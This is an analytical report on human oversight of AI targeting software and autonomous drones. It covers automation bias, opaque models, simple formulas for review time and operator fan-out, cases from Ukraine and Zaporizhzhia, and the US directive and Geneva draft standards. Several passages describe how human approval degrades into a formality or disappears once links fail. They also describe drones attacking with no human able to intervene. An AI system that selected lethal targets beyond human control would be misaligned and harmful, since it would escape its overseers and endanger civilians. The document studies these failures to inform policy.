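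Whichever account is right, the reported check shows how an approval can be real and still add almost nothing. Let e be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong proposals that the overseer refuses, and r the share of correct ones that the overseer refuses. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

e × (1 − d) / (e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × (1 − r))

At the reported error rate (e = 0.1), an overseer who refuses 80 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the correct ones reduces the share of wrong targets among those approved to 2.3 percent. An overseer who refuses one target in five at random looks strict but leaves that share at 10 percent. Checking only that the target is a man catches only the errors in which the target is a woman. If these were one error in twenty, the share of wrong targets would fall to about 9.5 percent.

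Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for 20 analysts. Ten minutes may still be too short to check a person's identity, but the length of such a check seems to depend largely on staffing and priorities.

Careful checking of each name would not address the number of targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. An officer who checks one name at a time may correctly approve every one without anyone asking whether the list should be so long.

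The commander also cannot see what the software left off the list. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which AI narrows the options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. Reviewing the remaining options carefully would not recover a missing one.

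### Can anyone oversee software they do not understand?

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Uri Maoz argued in MIT Technology Review that overseers cannot know what an opaque AI system is doing, so their approval carries little information. Engineers can list every number in a large neural network and still be unable to explain why it selected one target over another. The overseer sees a recommendation and perhaps a reason, but cannot tell whether that reason produced the recommendation. Maoz calls this problem an "intention gap" and considers the debate about humans in the loop a comforting distraction from it.

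Suppose targeting software has learned that trucks are easiest to hit when they are stuck in a crowd, so it ranks those trucks first. The operator sees a military truck and a high chance of success, and approves the strike. In the formula, d is close to zero for this kind of error because nothing on the screen would lead the operator to refuse.

But the operator could prevent this with a wider picture showing the crowd, without understanding the network. *Measure What the Machine Does Not What It Means*, a reply to Maoz, discusses a US strike on a school during the AI-assisted campaign against Iran in 2026. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence that did not reflect the building's long-standing civilian use. Publicly available satellite images showed a sports field next to it. If that account is right, someone could have prevented the strike by looking at a recent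 photograph, without knowing how the software worked.

People can control something without understanding its inner workings. A commander controls a lieutenant through training, knowledge of past conduct and clear limits, without seeing inside the lieutenant's mind. Controlling a weapon similarly requires knowing how it behaves in given conditions and being able to limit the damage. A drone that can fly only for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea is under fairly tight control, even if nobody can explain its network. Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, takes this view. He calls human approval of every strike "effectively dead" after Ukraine and places human responsibility in choosing the drone's program and mapping its limits.

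This reply works better for some limits than for others. A timer can end a mission and a small warhead can limit the blast even if the network fails. But a limit such as "military trucks only" depends on the network to recognise trucks, so it can be trusted only as far as tests have shown that the network does this reliably. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, that the battlefield has become a testing ground, and that AI systems are hard to evaluate by the usual methods.

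Opacity is therefore a serious objection to software that plans a campaign or ranks thousands of people, where the possible effects have no obvious limit and a wrong name looks like a right one. It is a weaker objection to a drone that has a small warhead, flies briefly and operates in an area that people have just checked. Better explanations would help only to a point. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* became more willing to accept the software's advice when they received more information, which helps only if the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues caution that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

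### When oversight helps

A human overseer can supply judgement that software lacks, as the captain of the Sides did, but premise 3 is too strong if it means that any person at the controls will do so. Whether they do depends largely on the resources available to them.

Overseers most obviously need time, but having more of it does not always prevent mistakes. The Patriot crews had too little, and fighter pilots may soon be in the same position. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing from a drone's list of targets in combat could fail to notice that a civilian aircraft was wrongly listed as a threat. The Predator crew in Uruzgan had more than three hours, but the extra time mostly gave them more footage, which they misinterpreted.

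Time helps when people use it to consult a source other than the machine or colleague the original claim came from, such as a list of aid convoys or the telephone call about the baker. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* notes that the debate about the legal duty to verify targets has focused on operators, including their time, knowledge and biases. The people who design the screen and choose its data sources influence whether a check is independent at least as much as operators do.

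Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request, because such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own results give some reason for caution, since participants had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

The evidence for training is stronger. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners, although neither result isolates the effect of any particular course. The experience of the Patriot crews shows that a course should teach the machine's typical mistakes and how often to expect them. Training can do little about exhaustion. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target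 cuing* studied people looking for underwater threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection even when they were alert, and when they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

Finally, someone who doubts a target has to be able to stop the strike. None of these experiments tested that authority, because participants could refuse without angering a superior or leaving troops exposed. The evidence comes from cases such as Uruzgan, where the analysts who saw children could report them but could not halt the attack. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended adding people to the strike team whose job would be to challenge its conclusions. This would require more people for every strike, while armies hope to have one person supervise many drones.

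## Lost radio links, short decision times and many drones at once

An overseer with good judgement must also be able to use it before the drone strikes. They can refuse a strike on the baker's truck only if they receive the drone's picture over a communications link, have enough time to decide, and are not busy with another drone. In an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Carey says that approving each strike depends on these three conditions and argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all of them.

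Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's count for the year to late October, which averages about 1,000 casualties a day. The ministry has reasons to overstate Russian losses, but even if the true figure were half as large, drone crews would be making many hundreds of decisions a day about whom to attack, because drones often miss or never arrive.

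### Keeping the link, or finishing without it

A drone's radio link is most likely to fail near the target, when the pilot most needs to see. There the drone is usually far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers, which drown out its video and the pilot's commands with radio noise. Hills or buildings may also block the signal as the drone descends.

Ukraine's drone commander, whom Carey cites, describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal. Other estimates put the depth at 15 to 20 kilometres and growing. Jamming routinely cuts radio links there, and each side also attacks the other's drone operators and their communications equipment. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an elite Russian unit, Rubicon, that hunts antennas and satellite terminals. Kramer reports in *A drone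 killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times, August 2026) that drone pilots have become prime targets too.

The most common technical answer to lost radio links is terminal guidance, which can finish an attack after the link fails. Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, has this as standard. According to CSIS, once the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows contrast and movement in the image without recognising the object. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

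With such drones, Carey writes, the operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. In that time, the target truck can pull up beside a bus, or software that follows contrast might switch from the truck to a car overtaking it. But a person still looked at this truck and chose it about 11 seconds before the strike, which nobody does with an autonomous drone.

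A fibre-optic drone stays linked to its pilot by unwinding a thin glass cable behind it. The cable carries the video and commands as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. Carey accepts that these drones allow human approval where radio fails. But CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. It also doesn't protect the pilot from attack.

### Drones that finished, or flew, alone

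People often cite four cases from the war as evidence that drones already attack without human approval. The cases differ considerably in how much the drones did by themselves and in how strong the evidence is.

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. President Volodymyr Zelensky said there were 117 drones and as many operators. According to Just Security, the operators selected groups of targets on their screens. The software could correct a drone's course after the signal failed, rank targets using its camera, and detonate the drone on impact.

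Whether this counts as autonomous depends on how one reads the phrase "specific target groups" in the US directive. An operator who selects a row of parked bombers has selected a fairly definite group, even if software picks the aircraft. The setting was also unusually easy for software, because a bomber on a military airfield is a lawful target whatever it is doing and does not move into civilian traffic. Spiderweb is good evidence that humans can still select targets when the link is unreliable, though in this case it took one operator per drone.

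Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine recovered that June and July carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Without a communication link, nobody could have approved or stopped an attack by the later drones.

A drone without a modem may be choosing its own targets or flying to preloaded coordinates, so CSIS also relies on the recovered computers and software, and on how the drones behaved. It reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as a decision by the group, but V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones. CSIS says only that Russia has "likely"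 fielded a fully autonomous drone, and calls its explanation of how the drones keep formation an inference.

In 2024, a Ukrainian company's drones reportedly killed two soldiers in an attack near Bakhmut. New Scientist made the attack public in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said there was no video feed or other connection to the drones and that his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Toggweiler adds that the drones destroyed a truck, in *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss news site Watson.

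Many outlets carried the story, but their accounts trace back to Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones. There was no video from the drones, so the number of dead must have come from someone who looked afterwards. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and qualifies its account with "if confirmed". The attack would not necessarily be the first of its kind, given the UN report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya.

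The evidence is much better for the strike on a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports that the Russian drones had no antennas and that investigators found stored pictures of the terrain, which the software used to navigate, and code showing which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were its own. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), about six drones flew in the group and none sent out a radio signal.

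Some doubts remain. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza points out that wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. The investigators and officers who examined the drones were Ukrainian. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, a Semafor report, Ruberry (2026) describes the three deaths as the first that experts believe Russia caused without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer, more narrowly, that this was the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. Even that is open to question, because CSIS writes that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

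It is also unclear whether per-strike approval would have saved the three. The Russian operators had already chosen the filling station and would probably have approved the strike when the drone arrived. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as recruitment centres. A pilot might, however, have steered clear of the wall that the drone hit.

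When a drone flies without a link, it is also hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that nobody can verify what such drones saw or targeted, even after the strike. That is too strong for Zaporizhzhia, where investigators could read the drones' computer, but only because some drones failed to explode and their makers had not encrypted the data. An army that lost contact with its own drones over enemy territory would rarely get them back.

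More cases are likely. In September 2025 Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reported that Ukrainian drones had decided when and how to attack. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, though Meduza knew of no deaths from them. The AI company Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group from using its model Claude to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026).

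### Seconds to decide

An operator's time to decide starts when the target appears and ends when it disappears or the drone has to commit to an attack. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a 500-metre gap between two woods in 30 seconds. A soldier running 50 metres between ruined houses at 5 metres a second is in view for 10 seconds.

According to *No tanks, lone soldiers* (Terajima, 2026), drones have made tanks rare at the front, and Russia now sends soldiers forward alone. A lone soldier is harder to see than a tank and easier to confuse with a civilian, so the operator has less time to make a more difficult judgement.

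But an attacker can often delay the decision. The operator can have a drone follow the truck past the second wood and ask headquarters about it on the way. The drone can follow only until its battery runs out, and before then someone may shoot it down or the truck may reach cover. In those circumstances, a ten-second decision saves a drone or catches a target that might have escaped. An army can weigh that military benefit against the chance of a mistake.

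Defenders facing an incoming weapon cannot safely wait for a better picture. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 25 kilometres away reaches the ship in 83 seconds and could sink it.

### How many drones one person can supervise

The number of drones a person can supervise depends on how long each can be left alone and how long it takes to check one. Researchers who study human control of robots call this number the fan-out. If T is the time a drone can fly unattended and C is the time a check takes, the number of drones is

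N = (T + C) / C

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds (T) and each check takes 15 seconds (C), one operator can handle five drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator checks the other four for 15 seconds each, then returns to the first. If a proper check takes 60 seconds, the operator can handle only two. An army that plans for five drones per operator therefore limits each check to 15 seconds, perhaps without noticing.

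The formula flatters the operator in two ways. It leaves no time for remembering which drone is which. If it takes 5 seconds to get one's bearings after each switch, a 15-second check becomes 20 seconds and the number drops from 5 to 4. It also assumes that the drones ask for attention in turn. Real targets appear at random. If each drone flying alone needs a check once a minute on average, the chance that at least one of the other four will call during a 15-second check is

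1 − e^(−4 × 15/60) ≈ 0.63

Another drone would interrupt most of the operator's checks. If that drone needed approval to attack, it would wait and the truck might get away, but if the operator could only veto the attack, the drone would strike before anyone had checked the target.

The same formula can also support the case for human approval. Over a quiet area where each drone finds a possible target once an hour, one person could spend a full minute on every target and still supervise (3,600 + 60) / 60 = 61 drones. With ten-minute checks, one person could supervise 7. Better software for flying the drones and searching for targets lets the operator leave them alone for longer and still make every decision to attack.

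In an assault, twenty drones might all find targets within the same minute. T is then close to zero, and one person can properly supervise only one of them. An army could add operators for assaults or make the drones wait for an available operator. Carey reports that operators in Ukraine already face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and that Ukraine plans for fewer operators, each supervising more aircraft, and eventually for fully autonomous attacks.

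### Carey's case against per-strike approval

Carey does not say that human approval never works. His argument is about what an army should mainly rely on:

1. Per-strike approval requires a link, time and attention.
2. Jamming and the sheer number of drones take these away in the fighting where armies most need a safeguard.
3. A safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because it passes off the machine's judgement as a person's.
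4. Therefore per-strike approval cannot be the main safeguard, and commanders should answer for decisions they have time to make before launch.

The second step holds for some of the fighting, but Carey overstates it by declaring human approval all but dead. Meduza reports that until recently both sides used machine vision at scale only to finish an attack after an operator had chosen the target. If the Ukrainian ministry's figures are even roughly right, drones that people aimed caused most of those 302,000 casualties. The figures show that operators kept choosing targets through years of heavy jamming, but not that they chose well, since many may have decided in a hurry.

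The third step treats two different failures of approval as one. When the link fails, everyone knows it, because no picture arrives and no approval can be sent. A drone that needs approval then does not attack, so some strikes are lost, but nobody is misled about what the safeguard does. If the operator's attention fails instead, the operator still presses the button, and the record shows a human decision that hardly took place. Carey's charge is fair when an operator approves a target every few seconds, but it gives no reason to drop approval when a crew controls a single drone by cable and has several minutes to decide.

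Carey also accuses the British armed forces minister of contradiction. The minister said there "must be a human in the loop", but also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". The statements are consistent if human approval is normal practice and removing it is an exception for emergencies. But then not every strike requires approval, and it matters a great deal who may declare the exception. If any commander whose link has failed can do so, the exception will cover much of the 25-kilometre zone, where links fail very often.

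### Aborting, defending and accepting the cost

A government that wants to keep human approval for each strike can require drones to abort when they lose contact. The drone might turn back until the signal returns, as in Corbett's fictional example, or come down in an empty area. The number of attacks lost depends on when the links fail. Say that out of 100 drones, 30 lose contact before anyone has chosen a target and 20 lose it after lock-on. Aborting whenever the link fails would prevent 50 attacks, while letting drones finish once a person has locked on would prevent 30. Under the second rule, each strike would still hit something a person had chosen seconds earlier, provided the software kept tracking it.

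If drones had to abort whenever they lost their radio link, the enemy would learn this and put jammers around whatever mattered most, so the lost attacks would include the most valuable ones. Fibre-optic drones could still reach some of those targets because they don't need a radio link. An aborted drone also comes down still armed, and one that lands in a field may kill a farmer months later.

Another reply is to allow autonomy only against incoming weapons, where there is too little time for a person to approve each response and the target is usually a missile or a drone with nobody in it. Carey points out that the commander of a warship with the Aegis system chooses in advance how the system will respond to different threats, rather than approving every interception. The Vincennes and Patriot cases show that a crewed aircraft can be mistaken for an attack, so even this exception needs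 limits on where and when it applies.

Kokhanovskyy's company is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This defensive system would keep a person in the decision, unlike the drones he says he sent towards Bakhmut. Interceptor operators often have more time to decide than a ship's crew does. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometres.

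The exception has to refer to the target, because nearly any use of force can be described as defence. A drone that circles over a trench and kills whoever approaches is defending the trench, but it is also selecting people to kill.

Neither reply helps an army that wants to hit trucks in an area where radio links are jammed, so the last option is to accept that some of those trucks will get through. Armies already give up military advantages to obey the law, for example when they leave a gun battery alone because it is beside a hospital. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many more strikes would succeed without human approval, so it is hard to judge how large the sacrifice would be.

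Some experts told Kramer that armies should eventually have to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell hits whatever is there, while a guided weapon can check what is there before it strikes. This is a good reason to prefer a drone with target recognition to a shell without it. But it doesn't support the argument that human approval leads to deaths as well as missed targets, because an army can require both target recognition and approval.

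Requiring a person to approve each strike will also be harder for some countries than for others. A country that strikes from a distance, with time to spare and no invader on its soil, can tolerate losing a third of its attacks to jamming. One that is short of soldiers and losing ground may feel that it cannot, particularly if its enemy has stopped requiring approval. The enemy's conduct does not release it from humanitarian law, but that law does not expressly require such approval, so a government that adopted the rule as policy could drop it when the war went badly.

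## How much human control is enough: the standards proposed and adopted

No treaty in force sets a minimum of human control over autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how to word such a minimum. Of the three main candidates, campaigners want "meaningful human control", the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a draft from UN talks in Geneva calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". None of these requires a person to approve every strike, although people on both sides often assume that at least one does.

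### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons. In 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what that promise covered. Its paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) starts from two premises that few people in the debate dispute. The first is that a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable. The second, which is the reason for the word "meaningful", is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

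According to Article 36, human control requires predictable technology and a user who has accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings. A person must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result. The group left open how much of each was enough, hoping states would settle this in negotiations.

Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They apply it to a whole system, which for a drone would include the operators, their orders and their screens as well as the aircraft. The system has to meet two conditions:

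1. Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons that bear on the situation, and to the facts behind those reasons. If the facts change so that people ought to hold fire, the system holds fire.
2. Tracing: at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

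The drone at the bridge does not meet the tracking condition, because the ambulance, the retreat and the ceasefire each gave its commander a reason to hold fire and none of them changed what the drone did. It might still meet the tracing condition if the staff officer who wrote the instruction knew how it could go wrong and expected to answer for it.

A human in the loop does not guarantee tracking, and a system can satisfy both tracking and tracing without one. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, someone approved every name, but a 20-second check that the target was a man could hardly establish whether he was a fighter, which mattered most. A captain who switches on a missile defence system for ten minutes over an empty sea approves no individual shot, but the system can still meet both conditions because almost anything that flies at the ship in that time will be a missile.

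But the tracking condition is hard to turn into a rule, because no system or soldier responds to every relevant fact. The people who ordered the Kabul strike, for example, did not respond to the child in the video. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how responsive a system must be, so two governments could accept their theory and still disagree about which weapons satisfy it. Their conditions would also permit an unsupervised drone if its software assessed surrender and civilian harm as well as a good officer does and someone could be held accountable for its actions. Those who object to autonomous killing on grounds of dignity would reject that result.

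### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "designed to allow" people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a design requirement. The directive also uses the term "judgment" instead of the campaigners' term, "control", and a commander can exercise judgment before launching a drone that nobody can control afterwards.

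A US white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" and rejects any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. In an example from the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

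The US directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It requires human judgment, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not mean a weapon operates with a human in the loop. A person can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official may have been describing current practice, which the armed forces could change without changing the directive.

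The same confusion can make officers more cautious than the policy requires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel who was developing counter-drone technology and thought the directive forbade him to use autonomy that it expressly exempts. Lawfare, a legal website, found that many people inside and outside the department believe the directive bans certain weapons.

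The directive comes close to requiring an off switch. It adopts the Pentagon's principles for AI, one of which, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The Lieber Institute article goes further and says commanders must be able to intervene and override. But the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator", so it can't require that a person be able to override all of them. A drone that shuts itself down on leaving its area might satisfy the principle without a radio link.

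### The Geneva draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Since 2017 they have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 collects the wording on which it had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that no part was agreed until the whole text was.

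The draft covers any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons whose target parameters are set beforehand, so a drone programmed to attack military trucks on one stretch of road for two hours would be covered.

The draft contains no definition of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Instead it gives the purpose, which is to make sure that both the use and the effects of these weapons comply with international law, and lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

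- People operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, with limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks it makes by itself.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for instance by learning during the mission.
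- People can deactivate it in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

A drone with no radio link can meet the fourth measure by disabling itself when its time runs out, because of the "and/or" wording. Taken literally, the fifth measure's reference to "military objects" would rule out aiming these weapons at people, but it is only an indirect recommendation.

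A weapon could meet nearly every requirement on the list and still attack something it should not. If the staff officer at the bridge had entered "army truck" instead of "truck", the instruction would have had a perimeter, a time limit, a military target type and a maximum of one attack, since the drone destroys itself. The drone would still have hit the army ambulance. Protection has to come from the human legal assessment and from a separate, firmer rule in the draft, which prohibits using these weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. An officer who followed that rule would see that ambulances were likely to come and would not launch the drone.

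In January 2026 the chair discussed the draft with observers, including campaigners and states outside the convention. Most considered it a good basis for negotiations, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Some wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people, and a statement that humans must always keep control of a weapon's critical functions. Others objected that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations, and that the word "significantly" would allow a weapon to make small changes to its own mission. They also disliked a paragraph that let states keep, for training and developing countermeasures, small numbers of weapons that could not be used lawfully.

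### Three hard cases

The three standards give different results for borderline weapons. One is Just Security's swarm, sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Another is the Kargu-2 in Libya, assumed here to have had no data link to an operator, as the UN report described. The third is Anduril's Altius, used as its chief executive describes, with a person making the final decision on each target. Neither the US directive nor the Geneva draft bound anyone in Libya, so the Kargu-2 row shows only how each would treat such an attack.

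| Case | Meaningful human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm hunting the scattered tanks | Passes only if the commander planned for scattering and the drones can respond to what they find, such as a crew surrendering | Possible; if the drones may choose tanks outside the original group, the swarm is autonomous and normally needs senior approval | Probably passes with tight limits on area, time and number of attacks, since tanks are military objects |
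| Kargu-2 attacking retreating forces | Fails unless the drones could recognise surrender, which nobody has shown | Not ruled out in principle; would need senior approval, tested limits and a lawful decision to launch | Probably fails if the drones aimed at people, or if nobody could anticipate whom they would hit |
| Altius with a person confirming each target | Passes if that person has enough time, information and authority to refuse | Passes easily; needs senior approval if it also has a mode intended to work autonomously | Counts as an autonomous weapon because it can act alone, but confirmation goes a long way towards meeting the standard |

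How much human judgement lies behind the swarm's attack depends heavily on how far the tanks could have gone. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes and 10 kilometres in twenty. The area it could be in grows with the square of that distance, from about 20 to about 314 square kilometres. A commander may know what is in 20 square kilometres of open country, but 314 square kilometres could contain villages and perhaps friendly tanks. The same order therefore rests on much less human judgement when it lets the swarm hunt across the larger area.

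The Altius can fall into different categories under the two texts because the US semi-autonomous category depends partly on intention, whereas the draft's category depends on capability. The Department of Defense partly reduces this difference by exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. A weapon that has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes goes to review even if troops normally use the semi-autonomous one.

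Better wording would not settle the Libyan case, because only the people who launched the drones know whether they attacked autonomously. The manufacturer disputes that they did, and if an operator approved each target, the Kargu-2 is in the same position as the Altius. The draft would have states investigate incidents through their own "internal mechanisms", so outsiders would be no better able to find out what happened.

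### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The standard is flexible, but the approval procedure is fairly strict. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

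At the first stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the designers have considered the risks to people and things other than the target, and that there are plans for realistic tests. The weapon must also keep its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. By the second stage, tests must have shown that the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers review it at both stages. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, it must go through the process again from the first stage.

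The directive sets no maximum error rate. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The glossary defines an unintended attack as any strike on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Because this definition depends on the commander's intent, the review covers, at least on paper, some of what went wrong at the bridge as well as breaches of the law.

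Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend drones, and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemptions for defensive systems cover only weapons that fire at objects, not people. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

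It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through it, according to Lawfare. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical dangers. According to Eisner (2026), a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, do not always closely follow its AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding doesn't show that anyone bypassed the senior review.

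### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11), gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. The memorandum does not instruct the Pentagon to weaken or strengthen the standard of human judgment. The new version must keep up with fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers".

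But that policy also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and correct it as needed. A drone that flies without a radio link would have difficulty meeting this requirement once in the air. If officials applied the definition strictly, the update could be more demanding than the directive it replaces, though the general push for speed makes that unlikely.

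A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in allied countries. Gallego (2026) wrote that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians or allied troops, in the hope that the host government would withdraw those rights. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat, how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. Within a week of the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not yet had a reply.

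Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the directive was written to adapt to new technology and that the armed forces would want reliable weapons anyway. He saw more to gain from a law that put humans at the centre of decisions to use force. The Senate's draft defence bill would have forbidden planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not define those levels. Another bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would also have required personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapon. That requirement is stricter than the directive, and personnel could not comply with it while jamming cut their link to the weapon.

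The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version and it is unclear what an update would change. Hegseth must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, so they may learn of it before the public does.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should be partly operational by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly. Its leader will have a strong interest in the wording of the update.

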